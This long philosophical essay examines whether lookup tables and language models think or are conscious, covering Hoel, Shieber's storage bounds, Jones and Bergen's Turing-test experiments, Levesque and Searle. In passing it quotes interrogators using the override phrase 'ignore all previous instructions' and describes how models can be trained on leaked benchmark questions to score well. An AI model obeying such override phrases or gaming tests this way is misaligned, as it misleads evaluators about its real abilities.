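McDermott attributes an intelligent program's mental states to the table that copies it. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel instead starts with a table that he takes to lack consciousness and argues from there that language models lack it too. His argument has five premises and concerns how scientists could test a theory of consciousness. They would compare what the theory predicts from a system's internal workings with what they infer from the system's reports and behaviour.

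1. There is a theory of consciousness that is both falsifiable and non-trivial. A theory is trivial if its predictions and the inferences depend on each other so strictly that they cannot disagree, as with "whatever acts conscious is conscious".
2. Any theory that calls a lookup table conscious is trivial, because the table offers it nothing to go on except which output follows which input.
3. For any language model that no longer learns, there is a lookup table with the same outputs, and also a very wide neural network, with a single hidden layer, whose outputs are as close as anyone likes.
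4. Inferences about whether a language model is conscious rest on its outputs, so they are the same for all three systems.
5. If swapping one system for another changes a theory's predictions throughout but leaves the inferences unchanged, the theory is false.

If a theory implies that the language model is conscious, it is trivial if it also implies that the table is conscious, and the swap falsifies it if it doesn't. Hoel concludes that basic language models in use, such as the original GPT-4, are not conscious. He makes the same argument about compression. Networks of different widths can produce identical outputs, so a theory that ties consciousness to how compactly a system stores its answers would predict differences in consciousness that don't show up in behaviour.

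Hoel thinks this argument does not apply to humans because they learn continually, whereas a language model's internal settings stay fixed and it receives the whole conversation again at each turn. McDermott's construction casts doubt on this. The Aunt Bertha program learns the judge's name and much else, yet a table can still copy an hour of its behaviour. Hoel answers that such a table is no longer a true substitute, because it takes the history as an extra input. But the judge types the same remarks and gets the same replies from both the program and the table.

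A year later, Hoel (2026) granted in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* that adding a minimal form of continual learning to an AI system would invalidate the proof. He now proposes making AI systems more like lookup tables to reduce their potential for consciousness, and suggests partial evaluation as one method. McDermott argues that a mind survives this same technique. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, because McDermott leaves felt experience out of his claim.

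Critics have attacked the first premise. *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails* points out that no theory of which systems compute is both non-trivial and falsifiable, yet nobody concludes that no system computes. An earlier post by the same writer, *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, objects that Hoel rules out two positions by assumption. Illusionism denies that there is anything to consciousness beyond what causes people to report it, and interactionist dualism holds that a non-physical mind affects the brain. Hoel replied that both positions are extreme and would also count against language models being conscious. That reply doesn't justify the premise, and Hoel's paper acknowledges that without it the argument shows only that no informative theory could count these models as conscious.

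### Equal outputs at exponentially different sizes

Julian D'Costa (2026), in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, objects to the table's size. Pythia 12B, a fairly small language model, accepts up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,688. The model takes up about 40 gigabytes, but a table of its outputs for every possible input would take up about 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes. D'Costa argues that a table has no behaviour unless someone builds it, so there are no observations from which to draw the inference Hoel wants to hold fixed.

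Hoel answered that a substitute doesn't have to be buildable. He says that if physicists could define a machine that would refute general relativity, the theory would be refuted even if the machine were too big to build. He is right that we can know the table's outputs without building it. But D'Costa also makes a better point, which counts against the fourth premise. Anyone who encounters a conversation like a modern language model's can infer that something with real internal structure produced it, because the table wouldn't fit in the galaxy. The inference from conversation to mind depends partly on what could have produced the conversation. An observer who learned that the speaker was a table might reasonably withdraw that inference, which would then no longer conflict with the theory's prediction.

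Hoel's other answer is that the table is only one end of a chain of substitutes. One of these is a single-layer network, but the theorem behind it guarantees only that some width is enough, not that the width is practical. At its widest, Hoel's network has one hidden unit for each possible input, which makes it a table in another form. He also offers the shortest program with the same outputs. This program can't be longer than the language model, so it avoids the problem of size, but there is no obvious reason to think it isn't conscious. Someone could hold that both the program and the language model are conscious and that only systems too large to build are not. Hoel could fairly reply that this view agrees with behaviourism about everything anyone could build, so no experiment would tell the two apart.

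Researchers who model vision disagree about a milder case. A recurrent network feeds its results back into itself, and copying it once for each time step unfolds it into a network without feedback. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) treats the two as computationally equivalent even if the unfolded one is impractically deep. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) holds that when unfolding isn't realistic, a network without feedback can't replace the recurrent one.

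This kind of unfolding enlarges a system only in proportion to the number of steps. McDermott's procedure does something similar when it writes out the loop, which makes the toy program at most fifty times longer for fifty digits. The exponential growth comes from the next stage, which prepares a branch for every possible input and takes the total to about 10^24 replies. Compilers can routinely write out loops, but preparing a branch for every input is practical only when there are few possible inputs. This suggests an answer to McDermott's question about where the intelligence could go. It could disappear gradually, as separate entries replace rules that covered many inputs at once.

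A stricter standard would count two systems as equivalent only if one can be converted into the other without exponential growth. The Aunt Bertha program would then be equivalent to an ordinary compiled copy of itself, but neither it nor a language model would be equivalent to its table. That would block both arguments as they stand. A behavioural test can check only whether outputs are equal, but McDermott's argument requires equal outputs to guarantee equal thinking, and Hoel's requires them to justify equal inferences about systems that an observer knows to be very different.

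## Shieber's case that limits on storage rescue the test

Shieber argues that a tester who tolerates a tiny chance of error can rule out a lookup table from conversation alone, as long as the machine is no larger than the universe. Such a table can match any program's outputs for a fixed time, which is why it seems that no behavioural test could rule it out.

### The compact conception

Shieber reaches his condition for intelligence in three steps, each offering a sufficient condition rather than a definition. The first counts an agent as intelligent if it replies sensibly on some occasion. He admits that nobody holds this view, since monkeys typing at random could in principle produce sensible replies. The second requires a capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, which excludes the monkeys but not the table. The third, which he calls the compact conception, adds that the agent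 must do this "without requiring storage exponential in the length of the sequence". Shieber adapts it from the amended definition in Block's eighth objection, replacing the ban on an exponential explosion of search with a limit on storage.

To support the compact conception, a test has to reveal how the machine would have answered other remarks and how much storage it uses. Nobody can read either directly off a conversation. The philosopher James Moor had argued that passing the test is good inductive evidence of intelligence. Douglas Stalker replied that a computational procedure might explain the pass better. Shieber doubts that anyone could decide, without assuming the answer, whether intelligence or looking up replies is the better explanation. He wanted a form of reasoning whose chance of error a tester could calculate, and he found one in theoretical computer science.

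### Proof by random questions

In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier of a claim by answering questions that the verifier picks at random. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Shieber illustrates it with graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs with thousands of points are not isomorphic, and the verifier lacks the computing power to check. The prover and verifier can proceed as follows.

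1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, relabels its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover says which graph he thinks it came from.
3. The verifier checks his answer against her coin toss.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled graph could have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance that a false claim passes k rounds is 1 in 2^k, or about one in a million after 20 rounds.

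Shieber offers this as an analogy and doesn't claim that the Turing test is an interactive proof in the mathematical sense. But he does calculate how strongly a sample of conversation can support a conclusion about a machine's capacity. He compares the problem to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the region is unlikely to cover less than half the board. The board represents all possible sequences of remarks, and the red region represents those to which the machine would reply sensibly. Shieber credits a machine with a general capacity if the red region covers more than half the board. The machine passes the test if it replies sensibly to at least 75% of k sequences drawn at random.

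A machine without the capacity would fail on at least half of all possible sequences, so in k tests it should fail at least k/2 times on average. To pass, it must fail at most k/4 times. By a standard result called the Chernoff bound, the probability that it passes by chance is below e^(−µδ²/2), where µ is the expected number of failures and δ is the fraction by which the actual number falls short of it. With µ = k/2 and δ = 1/2, the bound is e^(−k/16).

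| Number of tests (k) | Value of e^(−k/16) | Figure Shieber gives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 518 | 1 in 500 |
| 300 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^8 | 1 in 10^10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^27 | 1 in 10^27 |

The figure for 300 tests doesn't follow from the formula. Shieber says that at this rate a tester could examine a population the size of humanity and expect no false positives, but the bound allows nearly 60 among eight billion people. Reaching 1 in 10^10 takes 369 tests. Shieber (2006) made the same mistake in an earlier, shorter version of the argument, in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*. The mistake doesn't weaken his case, because the Chernoff bound is loose. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard result, gives a tighter bound of e^(−k/8), or about 1 in 2 × 10^16 for 300 tests.

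The gap between 50% and 75% allows for human lapses. If people reply sensibly to 99% of possible sequences, the chance that a person scores below 75% also shrinks exponentially as the number of tests grows. Someone who thinks 50% is too low for a general capacity can raise it, as long as the pass mark lies between the new threshold and the rate people achieve. If the gap is narrower, the tester just needs more conversations.

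### How long a table could last

Any one machine has a fixed size, so it's unclear what it would mean for its storage to grow exponentially. Shieber therefore turns the limit on storage into a minimum length for the test. In this version, an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to sequences of remarks at least as long, in bits, as the logarithm of its storage. A table that covers every n-bit sequence needs about 2^n entries, and one that covers only half of them still needs as many entries as a full table for sequences one bit shorter. A table with S bits of storage can therefore cover only about log2 S bits of conversation.

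This step depends on the questions being random. A judge's remarks fill a few pages, and a machine could store replies to only those remarks in very little space. We can conclude that the store must be enormous only by inferring from her sample that the machine could answer half of everything she might have typed.

The tester doesn't know how much storage the machine has, but the machine can't have more than the universe can hold. Shieber first assumes that every cube with sides of one Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, can hold one bit, which gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. He multiplies this by 10^79 cubic metres, a generous volume for the part of the universe that could affect a given place, to get 10^184 bits, and rounds up to 10^200. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is 664, which he gives as about 670. At one bit per character and five characters per word, 670 bits make about 140 words.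 Someone speaking at 200 words a minute would say them in about 40 seconds. Shieber calls this the critical Turing Test length.

The critical length depends on the logarithm of the universe's storage capacity, so it changes far less than the capacity does. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the critical length would be only about 800 words, or four minutes of speech. With the limit of 10^120 bits that Shieber considers more accurate, it falls to about 400 bits, or 24 seconds. These times assume that the judge talks without a break. Only her remarks add branches to the table, so if she speaks for half of the conversation, the table could cover a conversation about twice as long.

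A store the size of the universe would also be useless in conversation, because fetching a reply would take billions of years. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) uses this fact to remove the universe's age and size from the argument. If signal travel time is ignored, the longest test a store could support is 36.6 seconds. But a signal can't reach storage more than 36.6 light-seconds away in that time. A store of that radius supports a test of 27.2 seconds, which reduces the usable radius again, and the calculation soon settles at 27.1 seconds. The estimate falls further if the information a region can hold depends on its surface area instead of its volume, as work on quantum gravity suggests.

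| Store | Longest test the table could pass |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, one bit per Planck volume, ignoring signal time | 36.6 seconds |
| One bit per Planck volume, allowing for signal time | 27.1 seconds |
| Storage limited by surface area, allowing for signal time | about 18 seconds |
| The size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
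| One mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Only the last row uses a storage density that an engineer might consider realistic, and it allows about 19 words. Shieber concludes that limits this short are incompatible with the notion of a Turing test, and that the objection from memorizing machines is therefore invalid. His conclusion is right if the objection is that a tester might be talking to a complete table. But his argument doesn't defend the definition of intelligence that Block attacked, as Shieber conceded in 2007.

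### Language models in five- and fifteen-minute tests

Language models have now passed tests much longer than these limits. In Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026; first results released in 2025), each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The 284 participants, a mix of undergraduates and people recruited online, played about 1,000 games. The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With this persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was judged human in 73% of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 56%. With only brief instructions to seem human, they won 36% and 38%. ELIZA won 23%, well below the 50% expected if the interrogators had been guessing.

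Five minutes is arguably short, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of fifteen minutes each. They replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available, with GPT-5. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. A model that wins half its games does as well as another person would on average. Shieber's 75% mark therefore doesn't apply to these figures, because it measures the share of sensible replies, not wins against a human rival.

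Other experiments give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, in which the researchers expected the language and culture to give the model away. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided. The sample is too small to rule out that the judges had some ability to spot the machine. *Who are you?* (2026) summarizes an earlier game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. They recognized the model in 60% of the games that had one. This test was easier for the machine because the players had no human to compare it with.

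Shieber's reasoning is even stronger against a real model than against a store the size of the universe. Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, which has a base-2 logarithm of about 43. A complete table of that size would run out after about 43 characters, or nine words. In the fifteen-minute games, the typical conversation had 22 messages of up to 300 characters each, and about half came from the interrogator. GPT-4.5's size isn't public, but doubling the storage would extend a table by only one character. These models therefore did not have a stored reply for everything the interrogators might have typed.

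### What a pass leaves open

A machine can store far less than a complete table and still do little except look things up. One example is a table that uses only the judge's last two remarks. If each remark carries 100 bits, the table needs about 2^200 entries, or 10^60, however long the conversation lasts. Nobody could build that either, but it fits easily within Shieber's 10^120 bits. Because the table doesn't grow with the conversation, it would count as intelligent under the compact conception if its replies were sensible often enough. A judge could expose it by asking about something she had said earlier, so its success would depend on how often judges do this. McDermott would say that shortcuts good enough to survive a demanding judge amount to serious AI research, and he may be right, but the physical limit on storage doesn't establish it.

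The choice of questions causes more trouble in practice. The false-positive bound requires the tester to draw sequences uniformly and independently from all possible sequences, and no human judge does this. In the five-minute games, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings and experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Suppose that 80% of what judges say comes from a stock of familiar remarks, and that a program has stored good replies to all of them. Over 1,000 tests, it would almost certainly clear a 75% pass mark, though it could handle only a minute fraction of possible remarks. The bound of 1 in 10^27 would not apply, because the judges would be drawing most of their remarks from the same small set.

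Shieber points out that a judge can also do better than random sampling by using what she has already noticed to design her next question, which helps if she is looking for weak points. The most accurate interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators tried these tactics, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the tactics worked or whether more skilful interrogators happened to use them.

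Even with ideal questions, the conclusion that the machine is intelligent rests on the compact conception, for which Shieber gives no independent argument. He acknowledges that he has shown only that Block's argument against the test fails, and that some other argument might succeed. Many researchers evidently do not accept the premise for casual versions of the test. *RogueAI* (2026) observes that language models routinely pass casual imitation games, yet few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense, because fluent text is no longer scarce. This change of opinion doesn't show that the new opinion is correct.

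Jones and Bergen have better evidence for doubt. They suggest that the test measures how humanlike a witness seems, which is only partly a matter of intelligence. Interrogators explained their verdicts more often by the witness's writing style than by its knowledge or reasoning. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something. Some people picked ELIZA because they thought no AI would be so rude. The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, although it didn't improve the model's ability to reason. Shieber can accept that a machine may fail for superficial reasons, since he treats passing as sufficient but not necessary. But his premise also requires sensible replies to any remark, and a few minutes of small talk in a convincing teenage persona are weak evidence that a machine can give them.

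### Why a transcript convinces nobody else

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier. In the graph example, anyone could forge a perfect record by tossing coins and writing down each result as the prover's answer. The verifier has reason to believe the claim because she knows she chose at random and kept her choices secret. Someone who reads the record later doesn't know whether she did.

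Shieber argues that a Turing test is nontransferable in the same way. A judge might keep to a line of conversation she knows the machine handles well, or its programmers might have seen her questions in advance. In either case, the transcript would look just like that of an honest test. Researchers in his field call such a test a "cooked demo", and he says the only way to be sure a demonstration isn't cooked is to ask the questions yourself.

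The chatbot Eugene Goostman shows how much the result of a Turing test depends on who asks the questions. After news reports that it had passed such a test, Aaronson questioned it himself and published the exchange in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*. He asked whether searching the web for plausible answers would make a more convincing chatbot. The program repeated most of his question, said it hoped it had a right to its own opinion and proposed a change of subject. Aaronson also presented it with Shieber's analogy that trying to achieve AI by fooling more and more naive people is like trying to achieve powered flight by jumping higher.

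A reviewer of Shieber's paper objected that published experiments have the same weakness, since a scientist can fake a result. Shieber replied that readers trust the publishing system because failed replications and exposed frauds are fairly rare. A transcript can therefore persuade an outsider who has reason to trust the tester. Jones and Bergen gave readers such reasons by registering their hypotheses in advance, assigning the witnesses at random and repeating the experiment with different groups of people. A company that releases a few impressive conversations gives readers much less reason to trust it, because they don't know how many others it discarded or whether its staff had rehearsed the questions.

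Publishing a benchmark removes the secrecy that the proof requires. Until the questions are published, the person who wrote them is in the verifier's position. Afterwards, a developer can train a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and the storage this requires grows only in proportion to the number of questions. No critical length applies, because the machine only has to answer the questions on the list. A model could then score high with or without a general capacity, and only further tests, such as altered versions of the questions, can distinguish the two cases. Keeping the questions private solves the problem for whoever holds them, but everyone else has to trust that they haven't leaked. Testing a model on its developer's servers also discloses the questions to the developer.

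Turning live tests into benchmarks has a similar drawback. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) takes 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asks language models to pick out the human in each. This can measure how well a model reads a conversation, but the model can't follow up a suspicious answer. Jones and Bergen have also posted their transcripts online, so later models may have trained on them.

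The alternative is to generate the questions during the test. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) let one AI system question another. They name Shieber's work as the closest precedent for their more formal variant. A copy of system B talks either to another copy of B or to system A imitating B, then guesses which it is. A passes against B if the guesses are right at most slightly more than half the time. The researchers tried this with nine language models, and the scores ranked the models much as standard benchmarks do.

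Their definitions also expose two loopholes. First, an imitator that can consult a real copy of B during the test can forward every question to it, like Block's chess player between his two grandmasters. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore allow such contact only before the test. Second, B could ask for a password that all its copies share, and so unmask an imitator that matches B in every ability but has never seen the password. Letting the imitator question a copy of B beforehand removes this unfair advantage, but it also gives the imitator a chance to learn B's questions. The distinguisher then has to ask something the imitator couldn't have prepared for.

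## What a small program must contain

Shieber showed that a machine that keeps up a long conversation can't be a complete lookup table, but he gave no independent reason to think that such a machine understands anything. Some critics of the Chinese room argument have tried to give one, arguing that a program small enough to exist could converse that well only if it had the kind of internal structure found in minds.

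### The Chinese room

Searle's example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. The program stored general information about restaurants, so it could answer questions that a story left open. Given a story in which a customer received a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger.

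Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. He knows no Chinese, so he doesn't realize that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands out are answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

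A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by imagining that he memorizes the rules and symbols and does all the calculations in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he says he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates his narrow conclusion, that a programmed computer may appear to understand language without understanding it, from his broader claim that human minds are not computational systems. Arguments about program size bear on the narrow conclusion.

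Aaronson reports, but does not endorse, the critics' complaint that the story encourages readers to picture something as simple as a lookup table. The critics agree that a table wouldn't understand its replies. But they think nobody could explain the success of a compact, efficient program without supposing that it represents concepts, learns and reasons.

Searle never said that the room held a lookup table. His rules draw on stored background knowledge, and he insisted that no formal principles, however elaborate, would be enough for understanding. In one variation, the man operates water pipes and valves that reproduce the neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain, and Searle still finds no understanding. So the complaint applies to what readers tend to imagine, but not to what he claimed. It still matters, because his argument relies on what readers imagine when they judge whether a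 man who had memorized the book would understand Chinese, and the answer may depend on what the book contains.

### A person who cannot add

Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, describes a huge Chinese-English manual with instructions to translate each message into English, think of a reply and translate it back. Anyone who memorized it would know Chinese as a second language. The manual is no help to AI, since the reader gets the meanings from English, but it shows that Searle needs a book that a person could memorize without learning Chinese. Levesque argues that no such book exists. Because nobody knew what a suitable book would look like, he turned to a simpler task.

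In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return the total. The first book Levesque considers is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter and the second to choose a section, and after the twentieth he finds the sum printed on the page. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person isn't adding, even if he has memorized the whole book.

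There are (10^10)^20, or 10^200, possible lists, so the book needs 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, a generous estimate, and even then each atom would have to hold 10^100 sums. A book with 10^20 entries, about the most that anyone could store when he wrote in 2009, would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of containing a random list. The order of the numbers doesn't affect the total, so the book could print each set of numbers only once, but this would shrink it by a factor of at most 2.4 × 10^18 and leave more than 10^181 entries. Even this saving depends on building a fact about addition into the book.

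The alternative, which fits in a pamphlet, contains a ten-by-ten table that gives the two-digit sum of any two digits, such as 13 for 7 and 6, and instructions for using the table to add longer numbers. To add 7 to a running total of 096, the reader looks up 7 and 6, gets 13, and writes down the 3. He then looks up the 1 and the 9, gets 10, and writes down the 0. Finally, he looks up the 1 and the 0, gets 01, and writes down the 1, which makes 103. He does this for all twenty digits in the rightmost column, records the last digit of the result, carries the rest to the next column and works leftwards. The whole list takes 600 lookups, three for each of its 200 digits.

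Levesque says that anyone who memorized the pamphlet would have learned to add, though they might not know it. If Bob speaks French and French is Alice's first language, Bob can speak Alice's first language whether or not he knows it is hers. By the same reasoning, Searle's sincere report that he doesn't understand Chinese wouldn't settle whether he does.

Levesque also considers books with larger tables of stored sums.

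| What the book stores | Entries | Lookups for the whole list | Is the reader adding, according to Levesque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two single digits | 100 | 600 | Yes |
| Sums of two two-digit numbers | 10,000 | 300 | Yes |
| Sums of two ten-digit numbers | 10^20 | 20, plus carrying | Yes |
| Sums of twenty ten-digit numbers | 10^200 | 1 | No |

A reader with 10^20 stored sums is still adding, in effect in base 10^10, because he has to combine them to get the total. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, he could look up each answer in one step, and Levesque says that such a reader wouldn't know how to add. Levesque explains the difference by generality. The pamphlet covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, but people credit its reader with knowing how to add because perhaps one more page would extend it to lists of any length. No such change would extend the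 full table. On this explanation, the pamphlet's reader gets credit because its method carries over to cases nobody listed, and the pamphlet's small size is only a sign of that.

### Other ways to reach the total

Levesque still has to rule out a small book that produces the sums by some method other than adding. He argues that when there are too many answers to store, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. If a procedure does this for any list of numbers without outside help, he would call it addition, however bizarre it looked. He compares it to the multiplication method Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962, which looks little like the school method but is clearly multiplication. It takes about n^1.585 steps to multiply two n-digit numbers, while the school method takes about n^2.

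That is reasonable for arithmetic, but it makes his conclusion partly a matter of definition. He proposes to call any small, general and self-contained method "addition", without identifying a structure that every small book must share. Few people would object to that, but Searle would reject the corresponding proposal for Chinese, which is to call any small, general and self-contained method of conversing "understanding".

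A short book can also use a crude method. The reader could count up to the total one unit at a time, following simpler instructions than the pamphlet's. But a typical total is about 10^11, so at one count per second he would need over 3,000 years. Newman's chess program was also short but impractically slow. The reply to Searle therefore has to specify a program that is efficient as well as compact.

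Searle's story ignores the resources that computing requires, as if the man could do any amount of it. Someone who takes resource limits seriously might go further and treat understanding as a way to do cognitive work within them. On that view, people understand things because they can't store every answer, while a being with unlimited storage could have all the answers without understanding any of them. This would explain why the lookup table seems so unintelligent, but it wouldn't establish that understanding is the only method that works with limited resources.

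### From sums to conversation

The Summation Room gives a 12-character reply to a single 200-character message. Levesque thinks that if nobody can fake this exchange, it is ludicrous to expect an unrestricted conversation in Chinese to be easier to fake. He admits, though, that he can only argue loosely ("wave our hands") about the Chinese book itself.

The number of possible messages is a poor guide to how much structure a book needs. Suppose the room only had to report whether the last digit on the list was odd or even. A table of every list would still need 10^200 entries, but one line of instructions could replace it. The fact that the table is impossible to build shows only that a workable book must exploit some regularity in the messages. In the Summation Room, we know the regularity and can check that the pamphlet captures it. Nobody has shown that the regularities a short conversational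 program needs are facts about what words mean, and some of them may be facts about which words usually follow others.

A program also has more leeway in conversation than in arithmetic, because a remark has many acceptable replies, including a change of subject, while a list of numbers has one correct total. Levesque limits this leeway by requiring the conversation to be cooperative, unrestricted and as long as necessary, so that tricks fail sooner. An interrogator could ask what the angry customer would have done if he had ordered the hamburger for his dog, or if the waiter had been his son. A program that handles every such question probably has to keep track of the customer, the hamburger and how one affects the other, so it likely has some internal model of the story. The argument doesn't prove this, because a proof would have to cover every possible short program.

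When Levesque wrote, nobody had a book for open conversation to examine. Language models are now available as examples. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's games, would fill about 200,000 volumes of 400 pages each if printed at 5,000 to a page. The model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a person doing one operation a second would need about 26,000 years per token. This program is far smaller than a complete lookup table but far larger than anything readers picture when Searle talks of memorizing a rule book, and nobody has a reliable intuition about what having memorized it would be like. To learn what the model does instead of storing replies, researchers have to examine its internals, as some have done with networks that add.

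### Searle's answer

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, restated the argument without mentioning the size of the program. Programs are formal, in that they operate on symbols without reference to what the symbols mean. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things. Formal rules are not the same as meaning and are not enough to produce it. Therefore no program is enough for a mind, however compact or efficient it is.

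Searle gives a similar answer to people who appeal to complexity. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had suggested that a large enough network of simple units might have mental features that the units lack. Searle imagines a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one or more units. One man working alone, step by step, could compute anything the gym computes. Searle says that if the man wouldn't understand Chinese just by doing the computation, neither would the gym.

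That step leaves out time, since the man and the gym would give the same answers at very different speeds. A critic who thinks that understanding depends on resources can reject the step for that reason, but must then explain how doing the same operations faster would give the symbols a meaning. Levesque's example doesn't help the critic, because the pamphlet's reader is adding however slowly he works.

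Searle could also grant that this reader adds. In his 1980 paper, he says that his adding machine understands "exactly nothing", although it produces sums. If the pamphlet used unfamiliar marks in place of digits, its reader could give correct totals without being able to say how many apples are in two bags. Adding, in this sense, is a skill with symbols, whereas understanding Chinese includes knowing what the symbols are about. Searle objects that the man who memorizes the rules never learns that the word for hamburger refers to hamburgers.

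Levesque's example weakens one of Searle's comparisons. Searle points out that a computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest pizza, and he thinks that a simulation of thinking similarly produces no thought. But someone who simulates each step of adding is also adding. Some simulations do what they simulate, so Searle needs a reason to think that understanding is more like digestion than like addition.

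Searle's third premise is supposed to supply the reason. He calls it true by definition "at one level", because formal symbols and meanings are different things. But one thing can produce another that is different from it. For the stronger claim that no arrangement of formal rules could produce meaning, he relies on the Chinese room, and therefore on a judgement about a man who has memorized a book that nobody can picture. He also says that brains produce meaning through their specific causal powers. One of his examples is thirst, which some neurons in the hypothalamus cause when a peptide acts on them. That may help explain a sensation, but it doesn't explain how a word comes to refer to a hamburger. Until he can say which causal powers make words refer to things, he can't show that a running program lacks them.

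Searle's critics also have two gaps in their argument. They would have to show that every compact and efficient program capable of open conversation represents the things it talks about, and that a program with such representations understands what it says. Examining real programs could make the first claim more or less likely. It won't settle the second, because Searle would describe whatever it revealed as more symbols.

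## Aaronson on what complexity theory can settle

Aaronson's 2011 essay separates two questions that arguments about Searle's room tend to mix. The metaphysical question is whether a program that passed the Turing test would be conscious or mean anything by its words. The practical question is whether anyone could write such a program. Aaronson applies complexity theory mainly to the practical question, on which he argues against the physicist Roger Penrose.

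### What Penrose would have to claim

Penrose, developing an argument by the philosopher John Lucas, claimed that mathematicians can do something no computer can. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a machine that makes deductions by fixed, consistent rules can't prove that those rules are consistent. Penrose thought that human mathematicians could simply see that the rules were consistent. Critics replied that the theorem doesn't apply to a computer that may make occasional mistakes, as people do. Aaronson finds Penrose's answers to these critics unconvincing, but he begins with the simpler problem of what it would mean for people to be able to do a task that computers can't.

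People usually decide within seconds that someone else is conscious. Aaronson generously allows 10^20 bits for everything two people might exchange before one of them decides. Nobody could build a lookup table for conversations of that length, but it would be finite, and a computer can in principle consult any finite table. Computability theory concerns only whether a machine could do a task with unlimited time and memory, so it can't show that machines must fail the Turing test.

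Penrose recognized the difficulty and answered that a computer could just as easily contain lists of false theorems, and that it would be very unlikely to be right by chance, without understanding. Aaronson objects that this answer abandons the test. If we have to look inside the machine to find out whether it understands, then it doesn't matter which outputs a machine can produce, and Gödel's theorem was never relevant.

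Aaronson suggests that Penrose could instead have speculated that any program that passes the Turing test must need time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test. No program would then be much more efficient than the lookup table, and no computer within the limits of the observable universe could simulate a human brain. Aaronson says that this claim is not trivially false, but he sees no compelling evidence for it. People who think the brain is itself an efficient computer can easily explain why nobody has proved the claim, since they think it is false.

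Language models have since provided evidence against the speculation. Llama 3.1 405B did equally well in Jones and Bergen's five-minute and fifteen-minute games, with the same stored parameters. Two game lengths can't establish a growth rate, and Aaronson also had stronger tests in mind, which might involve vision, touch or playing an instrument. But the speculation is no longer plausible for short typed conversations.

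Aaronson considers what would follow metaphysically if Searle's critics were right. A polynomially bounded program would be sentient because of that bound, while an exponentially large table with the same outputs would not be. He says the idea flatters his "complexity-theoretic pride", but adds, "I find myself reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter." He leaves opponents of AI two options. They can accept, as Searle does, that a program might pass every test but deny that passing is enough, or they can conjecture that passing would require astronomical resources.

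### Knowledge as a method

Aaronson is more willing to use resource bounds to explain knowledge. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has about 13 million decimal digits. He asks why nobody can break the record by announcing "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1". That phrase specifies exactly one prime, and a program could eventually find it. He answers that we have a method for writing out the record prime in a number of steps proportional to its length, but he knew of no similarly efficient method that provably outputs the next prime.

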